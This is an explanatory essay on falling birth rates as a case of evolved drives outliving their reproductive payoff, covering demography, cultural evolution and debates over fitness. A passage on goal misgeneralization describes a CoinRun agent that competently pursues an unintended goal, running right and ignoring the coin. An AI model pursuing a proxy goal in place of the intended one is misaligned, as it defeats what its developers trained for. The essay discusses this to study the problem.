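# Can Culture and Institutions Correct Misgeneralized Human Drives?

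## What does it mean for a human drive to misgeneralize?

Humans inherit drives such as sexual desire, hunger, the pursuit of status and the urge to look after children. Natural selection favoured these drives because, for most of the species' history, people who acted on them left more surviving descendants. That link has since weakened. A couple with reliable contraception can have sex for thirty years and raise one child or none. The United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025) estimates that births per woman worldwide fell from around five in the 1960s to 2.2 in 2024. Religions, governments and families have tried to keep births up or to bring them back. Whether such efforts can restore what selection used to produce is a question for demographers and evolutionary theorists. It also interests some AI researchers, because a machine can similarly learn a goal that fits its training conditions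 but produces different results when the conditions change.

### Why selection built drives and not a wish for descendants

A gene spreads when its effects cause its carriers, or relatives likely to carry copies of it, to leave more offspring. Biologists use the term inclusive genetic fitness for how well an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives. They disagree about how to calculate it. Most theorists exclude any offspring that an individual has only because relatives helped it, a rule that *The Strategic Reference Gene* (Fromhage and Jennions, 2018) disputes. This disagreement has little bearing on low birth rates, because under either method a couple who stop at one child, and whose relatives don't have more children as a result, pass on fewer genes than they could have.

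The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby argued in *From Evolution to Behavior* (1987) that a mind designed to want fitness could not work, even though fitness is what selection rewards. For the sake of argument, they replaced fitness with something a person could count, the number of grandchildren produced by the end of life. They then asked how a mind with this goal would choose between eating fruit and eating feces. It would have to wait two generations for the result, and even then it could not know how many grandchildren the other choice would have produced. Watching the neighbours would help little, since their lives differ in many ways besides diet. The mind would also have no way to tell which options to consider. If a tiger were approaching, it would have to work out the grandchildren expected from running, singing and turning a cartwheel, and it would not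 finish in time to escape.

Their strongest argument is that a learner needs some signal that it has made a mistake, and no general signal exists for fitness. Having sex with a sibling and visiting one who has a contagious illness are both mistakes, but for different reasons, while helping a sibling is often not a mistake. The anthropologist Donald Symons made the same point in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990), where he compared a mind that runs on a fitness rule to a chess program whose only rule is "win".

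Selection could only build responses to things an animal can sense. In ancestral environments, for example, a sweet taste usually meant ripe fruit and therefore energy. People differed, partly for genetic reasons, in how much they liked sweetness. Those who liked it more ate better and left more descendants as a result, and over many generations the liking became close to universal. This process doesn't require anyone to know or care about genes. The result is a proxy drive, a motive that selection favoured because acting on it used to raise fitness. Symons sets out the same steps for men's attraction to signs of youth, and adds that selection could only produce a response to visible features that had gone along with a woman's age for a very long time, not a detector of age itself.

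### How a proxy comes apart from its target

A proxy drive depends on a regularity in the world, which may not hold for the people who inherit the drive. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, call a change in such a regularity an environmental "mutation" and give an example. People tend to lose sexual interest in those they spent their first years with. For most of history these were their siblings, so the tendency prevented inbreeding. Israeli kibbutzim, the collective farming settlements, raised unrelated children together in small groups. As adults, these children showed little sexual interest in one another, even though inbreeding was not a risk. The mechanism worked as before, but being raised together no longer indicated that children were related.

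The taste for sweet food follows the same pattern. An essay on the website Read the Sequences describes taste buds as adapted to near-starvation and a diet of apples and roast rabbit, but now operating in a world of cheap chocolate. The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* points out that if taste tracked fitness, people with too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant, which they don't. The entry's title comes from Tooby and Cosmides, who hold that organisms are "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers".

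Contraception is the larger case. Before it, sex between fertile adults sooner or later led to a birth, whether or not they wanted children, and the drive to care for the baby then took over. These two drives were usually enough to produce surviving children, so there was little selection pressure for a desire for a particular family size. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) describes a school of thought that explains low fertility this way. On this view, minds evolved to strive for sex and status, contraceptives broke the link between sex and reproduction, and two hundred years is too short a time for genes to adapt. Sexual desire is as strong as ever in this account but leads to far fewer births.

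But people still have to decide to use contraceptives, and the broken link does not explain that decision. Symons observes that most people in industrial societies consciously choose to have many fewer children than they know they could have. They know this because some couples of ordinary means have very large families, yet hardly anyone copies them. An essay in Discover magazine adds that people adopt unrelated children and take vows of celibacy. This is good evidence against a hidden wish to spread one's genes, since such a wish should show when people can plan. It is much weaker evidence about why they have two children rather than five. Status, comfort, the cost of housing and the example of friends could all affect that choice, which contraception only makes possible.

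Not every novelty breaks a drive. Symons reports Tooby's remark that people cannot have behaved too maladaptively since the invention of farming, because their numbers have grown so much. Farming changed nearly everything about daily life, but sex still led to children. *Evolutionary Mismatch in Mating*, a paper on research into partner choice, likewise warns that many modern customs are normal products of a flexible evolved psychology and can be explained without mismatch. Anyone who claims that a drive has misgeneralized therefore has to name the regularity that failed.

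Symons would object to the word "misgeneralize", since he thought it misleading to call maladaptive behaviour "off track". A hand with six fingers is off track because human development normally produces five, but no part of a human being specifies that fitness should be maximized, and no designer wanted it. Tooby and Cosmides do use "off-track" (in quotation marks), but they warn just as firmly against mistaking the "goal" of evolution for a goal of the organism. The objection is sound as far as it goes, since nobody fails at anything by having two children. But it is still true that certain drives exist because acting on them once led to reproduction, and that in present conditions it often does not. The "target" of selection means only that former result, and whether anyone should want it back is a separate question.

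### The runner and the coin

The term has a stricter sense in AI research, where the designer whom Symons found missing does exist. The standard example comes from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment and training makes actions that earn a numerical reward more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent started at the left of each level and had to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. During training the coin was always at the far right. The researchers then moved it to random places. The agent still dodged and jumped skillfully, but it had learned to move right, so it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

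Langosco and colleagues call the reward used in training the intended objective, *R*, and the goal that the agent's behaviour seems to serve the behavioural objective, *R′*. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in new conditions earns little reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimize an *R′* different from *R*. An agent that simply falls into a pit shows a failure of capability instead. To make the distinction exact, they compare *p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ), the probability that a goal-directed agent would take the observed path τ through the new environment, with *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ), the probability that a policy not optimized for any goal would take it. The agent has misgeneralized if its reward is low and, on average, *p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ) > *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ), which means that it seems to be pursuing a goal other than the intended one.

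An agent can score well even if it has learned the wrong goal. *CoinRun* (2023) reports runs in which an agent with the usual training picked up the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which did so in 55.50%. An agent that just heads right will run into many coins without seeking them. Similarly, the fact that most adults still have children does not show that descendants are their goal.

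A goal can misgeneralize only if training is varied enough to produce real skill and some proxy correlates with the intended objective during training but diverges from it later. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up proxies that are simpler than the true objective or that give more frequent feedback. They compare this to evolution, noting that people care more about food or love than about their number of descendants. They also cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience often earned more of the true reward when trained on a proxy. This is close to what Cosmides and Tooby had argued about minds. A learner with few clues may do best by pursuing a proxy, as long as those clues remain reliable.

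Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agents go for it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, after which the agent could handle coins placed anywhere. But both remedies change the original training. Human evolution included no equivalent of these unusual levels, because effective contraception arrived long after the drives were in place, so any correction has to come after the drives evolved.

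Language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, are also shaped in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict very large amounts of text. In post-training, developers use examples, feedback or reinforcement learning to shape how the pretrained model behaves. Experiments are needed to determine whether post-training can correct a misgeneralized goal.

### Culture as a second process

For human beings, the later process would have to be cultural. Cultural evolution is change in a population's beliefs and practices that occurs because people copy selectively and some of what they copy is likelier to survive. Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2015), in *Cultural Evolution*, name three requirements for this kind of evolution: individuals vary, they pass their variations on to others, and some variants are likelier than others to survive and spread. Their example is a young hunter who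 looks at the arrows of the three most successful hunters in the community and makes his own to the average length. If everyone learns this way and some length is best, arrows will under many conditions drift toward that length, even if no one understands aerodynamics. Learning from parents is called vertical transmission, and learning from other members of the older generation, such as teachers, is called oblique transmission. People can also pass beliefs and practices to their peers, which they cannot do with genes.

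People copy selectively. Colleran distinguishes between adopting a practice because it seems useful, imitating successful or prestigious people, and favoring (or avoiding) whatever is common. These habits evolved because they tended to serve genetic fitness, but they are also proxies for it. A learner who copies a successful hunter's arrows may copy much else about him, and even the arrows may have had nothing to do with his success.

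A corrective layer is a later process that pushes behaviour back toward the target an earlier process selected for. A religious duty to have children, a ban on abortion and a cash payment for a third baby could each be part of one. None of them repairs the proxy drive. A couple who have another child because the state offers them money feel the same sexual desire as before, but they now have an added reason to have a child, which may disappear if the money stops. Cultural norms spread when people copy them, and they can lower births as readily as raise them. Anyone who calls a norm, law or payment corrective therefore has to demonstrate that effect case by case.

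### Three things a correction might restore

To demonstrate it one needs a measure, and the usual one is easy to misread. The total fertility rate, or TFR, is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through one year's birth rates at every age. The definition in Our World in Data's *Fertility rate, total* (2024) adds that she must not die along the way. With five-year age groups the sum is

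TFR = 5 × (*f*<sub>15–19</sub> + *f*<sub>20–24</sub> + … + *f*<sub>45–49</sub>),

where each *f* is that year's births per woman in the age group, and the 5 is there because she spends five years in each. No actual woman lives through a single year at every age. Completed fertility, the number of children that women born in a given year have actually had by the end of their childbearing years, describes real lives, but it takes decades to come in.

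The TFR and completed fertility can diverge sharply. If every woman in a country put off her next birth by twelve months, the TFR would drop toward zero for a year and then recover, but completed fertility need not change. Demographers call this a tempo effect. *Cohort Fertility Measures Derived from Wpp 2024* (2025), which uses United Nations data for all countries, finds that swings in yearly fertility often had little effect on the fertility of birth cohorts and never changed it suddenly. A jump in the TFR after a new child benefit is therefore weak evidence that anyone will end up with a larger family.

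Replacement level is the fertility at which a generation replaces itself, about 2.1 children per woman where child mortality is low and higher where more children die. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, whose work IntelliNews covers in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, put the global figure nearer 2.2.

Replacement level is also one of three targets a correction might aim for. It is the natural target for a government that wants a stable population, and immigration can make up for a shortfall in births. The second target is genetic fitness, which depends on how well some people's genes spread compared with other people's, so no fixed number of children is enough. In a country where everybody stops at two, many couples could have left more descendants. The third target is the number of children people say they want. The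 United Nations reports that in low-fertility countries, families usually end up smaller than people had hoped for, and more people stay childless than had planned to. In high-fertility countries, unintended pregnancies remain common, so a policy that gave people the families they wanted could well lower the birth rate.

So whether culture and institutions can correct the drive may depend on the target. Suppose that women in some country have 1.4 children on average and would like 2, and that cheap childcare raises completed fertility to 1.9. This closes most of the gap between how many children women want and how many they have. But without immigration the population will still shrink slowly in the long run, and nearly every couple will still have fewer children than they could have raised. A ban on contraception might raise the birth rate more, but it would do so by giving people children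 they had tried not to have.

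## Did natural selection lose its target when birth rates fell?

The demographic transition is the change from short lives and large families to long lives and small ones. Usually child deaths fall first and births fall later, and the population grows quickly in between. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* (Liu, Rotkirch and Lummaa, 2012) reports that births in most of Europe began to fall in the second half of the nineteenth century and kept falling until about 1970. The study used Lutheran church registers to follow 1,947 mothers from three Finnish parishes. Women who had their first baby in the 1880s had 5.3 children on average, and 73 percent of these children lived to age 15. For women who started in the 1970s, the figures were 2.1 children and 99 percent. By then Europeans were also delaying their first child, from age 25 or earlier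 to around 30, and fertility often dropped below two births per woman.

Other regions followed later. In 1994 four in ten of the world's countries and territories still had 4.0 or more births per woman, and by 2024 a third of these had fallen below 2.1. The United Nations now puts 55 percent of countries and territories below that level, and they hold more than two thirds of the world's people. They include India, Brazil and the United States, as well as China, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine, where the rate is below 1.0. Some of this decline is a tempo effect, meaning that annual rates fall while women are postponing births. In 1994 no country with fertility below 2.1 had a mean age at childbearing above 30, and by 2024 two thirds of low-fertility countries did. But delay alone cannot explain a decline that has lasted for generations, and the Finnish figures, which count completed families,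 show the same fall.

The United Nations expects the world's fertility rate to fall to 2.1 children per woman in 2050. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think it has probably dropped below replacement already, in 2026, for the first time in history. One of their reasons, IntelliNews reports, is that 37 countries recently recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 percent. They also fitted a model to 236 countries, separating a trend that all of them share from each country's own. The shared trend peaked in 1978. Of the separate national trends, 219 point downward and none is levelling off. In their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they add that births have dropped most outside the rich countries and among women with less money and schooling, and warn that nothing in an economy pushes fertility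 back to 2.1.

Birth rates still differ widely between regions. Africa averages 4.1 births per woman, according to PRB, a population research organisation in Washington, with national rates ranging from 1.2 in Mauritius to 6.0 in Chad. Asia's rate fell to 1.9 in 2024, and Singapore's was 0.87 in 2025. *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States* (Chamie, 2026) puts the US rate at a record low of 1.6.

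### Why the fall is a problem for evolutionary theory

In 1986 the demographer Daniel Vining called this decline the "central theoretical problem of human sociobiology", which Colleran (2024) quotes in *A Theory of Culture for Evolutionary Demography*. Sociobiologists study social behaviour as a product of natural selection. Colleran explains that they assumed people strive for things like status, wealth and social approval, rather than planning to maximize their descendants. They also assumed that for most of human history, people who got these things left more children.

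Animals usually breed more when food is plentiful, yet Europeans had fewer children as they grew richer and healthier. Either worldly success no longer leads to more descendants, or small families raise fitness in some way that birth counts don't capture. Vining's challenge prompted a large body of research, much of it on whether small families might be adaptive.

### The quantity–quality trade-off

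Parents have limited time, food and money, so each extra child leaves less for the others. The economist Gary Becker used this trade-off to explain why richer parents don't necessarily have more children. They value the "quality" of children as well as their number, and may prefer to spend more on each. *Economic Theories of Fertility Choice* (Hannusch and Yum, 2026) still lists the trade-off among the main explanations for the twentieth-century decline in birth rates, along with women's rising wages, household technology and better survival. But in Becker's account, parents seek their own satisfaction, so a choice that serves them well could still leave them with fewer descendants.

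The evolutionary version comes from the ornithologist David Lack, who proposed that birds lay about the number of eggs that gives them the most young they can feed. Birds that lay more lose chicks to hunger, and birds that lay fewer leave fewer offspring than their neighbours. Researchers have tested this by moving hatchlings between nests, with mixed results. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, describe kestrels that raised more young from enlarged broods but were less likely to survive to breed again, so they raised fewer young over their lifetimes.

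For people, the argument needs more than evidence that children in large families do somewhat worse. Write *n* for the number of children a couple have and *w*(*n*) for the average number that each of those children goes on to have. The couple's grandchildren then number

*G* = *n* × *w*(*n*).

Adding one more child raises *G* unless *w* falls by more than a fraction 1/(*n* + 1). A couple with two children would therefore have fewer grandchildren by having another only if that child cut the average size of their children's own families by more than a third. Defending the two-child family as adaptive would require finding a penalty that large.

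Lynch (2016), in *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland*, looked for the penalty in a national genealogy. The study covers 167,280 people born between 1700 and 1919, in a population without modern contraceptives. Each additional sibling was associated with about 0.07 fewer children and nine months less of life. Lynch concludes that large families disadvantaged the children in them. Multiplying family size by the average number of children each sibling later had gives a rough estimate of the effect on the parents' number of grandchildren.

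| Children in the family | Children each of them later had (Lynch) | Implied grandchildren |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.71 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2.55 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 2.46 | 12.3 |
| 10 | 2.11 | 21.1 |

People with more siblings had fewer children themselves, but the grandchildren gained from an extra child far outnumber those lost. If each sibling always lowered the average by 0.07, *G* would equal *n* × (2.71 − 0.07(*n* − 1)), which does not peak until *n* is about 20. The averages are approximate because Lynch adjusted them for the decade of birth, and the genealogy has no data on wealth. Parents who could afford many children may also have been able to give each of them more, which would hide part of the reduction. But going from two children to three lowered the average size of the children's own families by less than 2 percent, and the drop would have to exceed 33 percent for the third child to leave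 the parents with fewer grandchildren.

Iceland was not unusual in this. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder reviewed studies of farming and historical populations with high child mortality and found that children in large families died more often. Yet only one study found that parents with the most births ended up with fewer surviving children than parents with somewhat fewer births. The review also describes a bias opposite to the one wealth creates. Parents who lose a child often have another to replace it, so child deaths can cause large families as well as result from them, and studies may therefore overstate how much a large family raises child mortality.

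Having few children is more plausibly adaptive where children need an inheritance to marry. Research on Kenyan herders and farmers in the 1980s and 1990s, which Liu and colleagues summarize, suggested that children's chances of finding a partner and having families depended on how much wealth they inherited. Parents who divided a herd among too many heirs could end up with fewer grandchildren. For small families to have the same advantage in an industrial country, education would have to improve children's chances of having families, as an inherited herd did in Kenya.

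Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) studied how low fertility affected later generations, following a large group of Swedes born during the demographic transition and their descendants across four generations. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder report in their review that low fertility was associated with better school performance, more education and higher adult income among the descendants, which is what parents who invest in fewer children hope for. But they conclude that in populations going through the transition or past it, low fertility raises descendants' social and economic success but not their reproductive success. Wealth might still increase a family's reproductive success in the long run if richer families were more likely to survive a later famine or epidemic. Four generations of data can't rule this out, but they show no sign of it.

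The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan reached a related conclusion from the families of men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, in the 1990s. As Liu and colleagues describe his reasoning, people evolved to seek status for themselves and their children because status once brought mates and descendants. In a modern economy, status depends largely on income and income on education, which is expensive, so parents who follow the same urge put their money and time into a few children. Kaplan accepts that parents trade the number of children against investment in each, but he does not treat small families as adaptive. In his account, parents still seek status even though it no longer brings them more descendants.

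### A safe number of children

Liu and colleagues offer a different defence, and their data suit it better because they span the whole Finnish transition. They suggest that mothers were avoiding what they call breeding failure, which means raising no child to adulthood. If each child survives with probability *s*, independently of the others, the chance that none of *n* children survives is (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At the survival rate of the 1880s, a mother with one child had a 27 percent risk of losing that child. By the 1950s the risk was 1 percent. In the early decades, larger families faced higher risks than the formula gives, presumably because deaths clustered in some households. Liu and colleagues estimate that a mother needed about four children in the 1880s to reduce the risk to 5 percent, and about three in the 1900s. Average family size followed, reaching roughly three in the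 1930s.

Liu and colleagues also counted how many of each mother's children went on to have children themselves. The average was 2.0 both for women who started their families in the 1880s and for those who started in the 1950s, although the earlier group had given birth more than twice as often. The later group's children were more likely to survive, and those who survived were more likely to become parents. The researchers conclude that a mother of the 1950s was just as "fit" as one of the 1880s. However, only about a third of the mothers had complete records of whether their children reproduced, and the study doesn't include women who never had a child.

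Even with perfect records, it would be wrong to compare mothers of the 1950s with women of the 1880s, because a woman's genes spread or declined relative to those of other women in her own generation. In every decade, mothers with more births generally had more children who became parents. Having more children did not reduce each child's chance of surviving or reproducing. Nor were the children of richer parents more likely to become parents themselves, which is a problem for any theory in which wealth makes up for having fewer children. A wish to avoid ending up with no surviving children may well have shaped Finnish families, though Liu and colleagues say that its mechanism is unclear. But it would lead people to have a safe number of children rather than the number that leaves the most descendants, and it does little to explain why so many people now have none.

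### Is fitness a target at all?

These studies compare what people do with what would maximize their fitness. The writer Kaj Sotala argues that this comparison is based on a mistake. In his view, selection favours particular traits, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them. His argument is part of a dispute that began among people who use human evolution as a warning about AI.

Sotala's example is a breeder who likes pale moths. Suppose wing colour depends on one gene with a light and a dark version, and that out of 100 moths, 36 carry two light copies, 48 carry one of each and 16 carry two dark copies. The breeder lets all of the palest moths reproduce, three quarters of the mixed ones and half of the darkest. In the next generation, the light version rises from 60 percent of all copies to 67.5 percent. If each breeding moth passes on 100 copies, the light version has a fitness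 of 45 and the dark version 32.5. These numbers are correct, but it would be odd to conclude that the breeder was trying to produce fitness. The breeder wanted pale moths, and any trait the breeder chose would have had the higher fitness. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports this reading. It compares four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that each can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection, so the basic theory of evolution can do without the word.

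Natural selection favours whichever traits lead to more descendants, so the favoured trait can change with the environment. In industrial England, soot darkened the surfaces where peppered moths rested. Dark moths replaced pale ones because birds ate fewer of them and they therefore left more offspring. When the air became cleaner, pale moths left more offspring and became common again. A breeder might prefer pale wings regardless of how many offspring the moths have, but nobody is choosing in the wild, so it is misleading to say that evolution wanted something from us. It still makes sense to ask whether a trait that spread because it led to more descendants continues to do so.

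Sotala thinks that human desires have changed less than the story about contraception implies. Hunter-gatherers could limit their families by killing or neglecting infants, so sexual desire alone was never enough to produce surviving children. People also had to want to keep them. On this account, selection shaped people to weigh children against other things, which led to small families among foragers, for whom children were a burden, and larger ones among farmers, who could put them to work. Sotala thinks modern couples still weigh children this way, in circumstances more like foraging than farming. Sotala also cites a 2022 survey in which 78 percent of people either had children or wanted them.

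Infanticide is a poor equivalent of contraception, since the mother has already borne the dangers and strain of pregnancy. But even if Sotala is right about the weighing, it could continue unchanged and still have new results. Among the !Kung, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa, the anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones found that babies born close together were much more likely to die, so a mother who spaced her births widely may have ended up with nearly as many surviving children. (This is uncertain, because later studies of hunter-gatherers did not find that women with more births over a lifetime lost a larger share of their children.) A Finnish mother in the 1950s, whose children would almost certainly survive, gave up more surviving children when she stopped at two. Sotala gives good reason to doubt that a new desire has replaced the old ones, but the old desires can still misgeneralize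 if their results have changed.

### Eight billion people as a measure of success

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell accepts that selection can have a target, something like the number of copies of a species' genes, and argues that humans have hit it. Cannell scores humans more than 10,000 times higher than a typical great ape species. With about eight billion people alive, that would put the typical ape species at a few hundred thousand animals or fewer. In Cannell's view, contraceptives don't change this result because the total matters, not how any individual behaves. If human intelligence tended to defeat reproduction, one might also expect to find the ruins of earlier intelligent species that had stopped breeding, and nobody has found any. Cannell grants that people would not be here to notice if their own ancestors had stopped breeding, but points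 out that they could still have found traces of other species that did.

The total largely reflects a past in which births were high and deaths were falling. According to the United Nations, annual births worldwide peaked at 146 million in 2012 and are now around 132 million. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the population to peak at about nine billion around 2056, while the UN expects it to reach 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Cannell replies to such worries that genes for wanting children would spread if other safeguards failed. That depends on how fast selection works compared with social change. For now, his argument shows that human drives have not led to extinction.

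A reader of Cannell's essay raised a more basic objection: selection favours genes that increase their share of the gene pool, whatever happens to the pool's total size. The reader imagines two genes. Gene A gives its carriers slightly more offspring than other members of the species, but each copy slightly lowers everyone's reproduction. Gene B gives its carriers slightly fewer offspring, but each copy slightly raises everyone's reproduction. In a population with limited food and space, A spreads until every member has it and B disappears, even if A eventually drives the species to extinction. Another reader finds this standard odd, since a gene that cut a population from a million to ten while rising to 100 percent of it would count as a complete success. Cannell answers that a gene like A could spread so successfully that it fails in the long run, because selection also acts on whole species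 and favours defences against such genes. Selection does act on species, but most of it takes place between genes within a species, as the first reader says. A rule based only on population size would therefore give the wrong prediction about A and B.

This objection also means that the fall in global fertility from five births per woman to about two does not by itself show that people are failing by the standard of relative gene frequency. If every couple had half as many children, the population would shrink, but each gene's share would stay the same, apart from chance. Comparisons within a population are better evidence. In Finland and Iceland, for example, people with larger families generally left more descendants than those with smaller ones. By not having larger families, most people today pass up a large gain in relative gene frequency, whether the population is growing or shrinking.

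### Children without their parents' DNA

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the remaining defence, that selection seems to have succeeded in giving people its goal because so many want children. In *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online material for their book on how advanced AI could end humanity, they argue that few people act as though they want copies of their genes. People compete for promotions and places at famous universities far more than for chances to donate to sperm and egg banks, which have to pay their donors. Most tyrants could have tried to father thousands of children and didn't.

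Yudkowsky and Soares then imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery. It makes the person immune to every illness and prolongs healthy life, without changing their personality or causing any harm. They expect that many parents would be delighted for their children to have it, and that nearly everyone would accept it once it was cheap and reliable. The parents would lose the genetic copies but keep everything they value about their children. If this prediction is right, people want children and families, and care about genes only as a means, if at all.

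Nobody has run this experiment, and some people might refuse the treatment because they want a biological connection with their children. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a few people may care about their genes for their own sake. Still, the conclusion is plausible, and it fits Cosmides and Tooby's argument that selection had to work through things a person can perceive. Parents can see a child's face and hear the child cry, but for nearly all of history nobody knew that DNA existed.

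The thought experiment explains less about why births have fallen. Children today do carry their parents' DNA, so a couple who wanted eight children only because they enjoy children's company would spread their genes just as well as a couple who wanted eight in order to spread their genes. The difference between these two desires could matter a great deal with some future technology, but it can't explain why a couple stops at two. They may love children as much as their great-grandparents did and still feel that two are enough.

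## Did culture cause the fall in births?

People get their idea of a normal family partly from parents, neighbours, priests, teachers and, more recently, television characters. If culture helped to lower births, anyone hoping it will raise them again has to explain why the same habit of copying others would now favour larger families.

Contraceptive technology can't fully explain the fall in births. Alvergne and Stevens (2021), in *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics*, point out that European fertility began to fall about two centuries before the pill went on sale. In sub-Saharan Africa, fertility remains high on average, although many parts of the region have modern contraceptives. Blanc (2023), in *The Cultural Origins of the Demographic Transition in France*, dates the first national decline to France around 1760, when couples relied mainly on withdrawal, a method that appears in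 the Bible. People had therefore long been able to have sex without having many children, and births fell when more of them chose to do so.

The demographer Ansley Coale thought that births fall once three conditions hold. Couples must see family size as something they may choose, they must stand to gain from having fewer children, and they must know how to prevent births. Beach and Hanlon (2021), in *Culture and the Historical Fertility Transition*, note that economists have mostly studied the second condition. Cultural explanations concern whether couples feel free to choose and what family size they consider normal.

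### Copying people who have few children

The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson proposed the best-known cultural explanation, which Colleran sets out in a review. It rests on prestige bias, the tendency to copy successful or admired people. Learning by trial and error which habits lead to success is slow and risky, so it often pays to copy someone who is already successful. But, like the young hunter copying arrows, an observer may also pick up habits that didn't lead to that success.

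For most of history this habit did not reduce births, because successful people generally had more children. In industrial societies, however, the most admired positions are scarce and go to people who train for years and compete hard for promotion. People who postpone children, or have fewer, have more time to compete, so the winners tend to have small families. They are also the people others notice. A teacher with one child may have a thousand pupils over a career, and any of them can pick up the teacher's respect for education and ideas about how to live sensibly.

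Boyd and Richerson call such people "cultural parents". They can spread a preference for small families even though they have fewer children to inherit it. A pupil who copies a teacher's career will probably end up with a small family, even if nobody recommends having one.

This explains the spread of small families better than their origin. Colleran notes that most models of the process simply assume that high-status people have fewer children. It is also hard to tell copying from calculation. A couple who see that their richer neighbours have two well-educated children may imitate them because they have worked out that a small family would benefit them.

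### Encouragement from relatives

Lesley Newson and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on admired people. An aunt shares genes with her niece, so the aunt's inclusive fitness rises if her niece has a baby, but not if a colleague does. Selection could therefore have left people slightly more inclined to encourage relatives than others to have children. In a village where people talk mostly to relatives, even a weak bias like this can sustain a norm of large families when combined with natural selection.

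Schools, migration and paid work then bring people into contact with classmates, workmates and friends. If these new acquaintances encourage having children even slightly less than relatives do, young adults form their idea of a normal family with less encouragement than their parents had. They pass that idea on in turn, so the family size people consider normal can fall over several generations, even if none of these acquaintances opposes having children. Researchers call this the kin-influence hypothesis.

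If Newson is right, women whose social lives revolve around relatives should be slower to limit their families. Boyd and Richerson's explanation implies that it should matter more whether people can see successful men and women with few children.

### The same economy, different norms

Economists can explain much of the decline without assuming that couples copied one another. Children cost more when they go to school instead of working on the farm, and when a mother who stays at home gives up a good wage. If employers pay well for education, Becker's trade-off between the number of children and spending on each also favours small families. Couples who worked this out alone would start having smaller families at about the same time, and a new norm might follow the new behaviour rather than cause it.

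Some evidence supports this. Alvergne and Stevens cite research in India and Ethiopia that links family size, or how early women took up contraception, to how strongly having children competed with other goals. But the best-known correlation, between education and small families, fits every explanation. Colleran points out that schooling raises the cost of children and also exposes young people to teachers, mass media and new acquaintances. A better test would compare people who face the same prices and wages but belong to different cultures.

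Beach and Hanlon found such a comparison in Canada. The birth rate in England and Wales began to fall sharply in 1877, in every region and in both town and country. They asked whether English-speaking Canadians began having fewer children at the same time and French-speaking Canadians did not. Canada had no register of births, so they counted young children in the censuses of 1871, 1881 and 1891.

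Before 1877, fertility was about as high in mainly British Ontario as in mainly French Quebec. Beach and Hanlon estimate that it then fell by 12 to 13 percent in a county with only British-origin residents, relative to one with only French-origin residents. The difference was smaller among women living in the same county, where British-origin women had about 5 fewer births per 1,000 women each year than their neighbours, a drop of 4 percent.

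In the United States, married daughters of British immigrants also reduced their fertility relative to married daughters of other European immigrants, by about 3 births per 1,000 a year. In the Cape Colony, in what is now South Africa, fertility also fell more where a larger share of the white population was British rather than Afrikaner, although the data there are more limited. It is hard to think of an economic change that would have affected British families in Ontario and the Cape at the same time but not their neighbors.

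In 1750 France was poorer than England and only half as literate, yet its births fell a century earlier. Blanc studied the fall using family trees posted on the genealogy website geni.com. He kept 31,553 people whose trees included more than a single line of descent, so that he could count brothers and sisters as well as direct ancestors. The average number of children fell from about 4.5 to 3.5 in the forty years or so after 1760, while English women were having nearly six.

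Blanc attributes the fall in births to the declining influence of the Catholic Church, which condemned withdrawal. Wills in Provence traditionally opened by commending the soul to God, the Virgin and the saints. Historians found that only 13 percent of wills used secular language in the 1690s, but more than 80 percent did by the eve of the Revolution. To compare regions, Blanc uses an oath of loyalty to the state that the revolutionary government demanded of the clergy. He assumes that the Church was still strong where many priests refused the oath in 1791.

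Among people born after the decline began, those from districts where every priest refused had about one child more than those from districts where none did. Before 1760, fertility had not clearly differed between these districts. Blanc also looked at 1,438 people whose parents had moved from elsewhere. Among those born in the same district, people whose parents came from more religious places had more children. Since people born in the same district had grown up in the same local economy and under the same officials, the difference probably came from something they learned at home.

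The French evidence is limited because the oath came some thirty years after births began to fall. Couples who practised withdrawal may have drifted away from a Church that called it a sin, so smaller families may have caused some of the secularization. The comparison with earlier decades makes it unlikely that these places had always differed, but it can't fully separate the effect of secularization on births from the reverse. Still, the finding fits a wider pattern reported by Spolaore and Wacziarg (2019), in which low fertility spread sooner to European societies whose languages and cultures were closer to those of France.

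Both studies leave a role for economic reasons. In Blanc's data, the link between religion and the timing of the decline was about twice as strong in densely populated areas, where couples probably had more reason to want small families. Beach and Hanlon think that British couples already had strong incentives to have fewer children, but that Victorian morality kept them from doing so.

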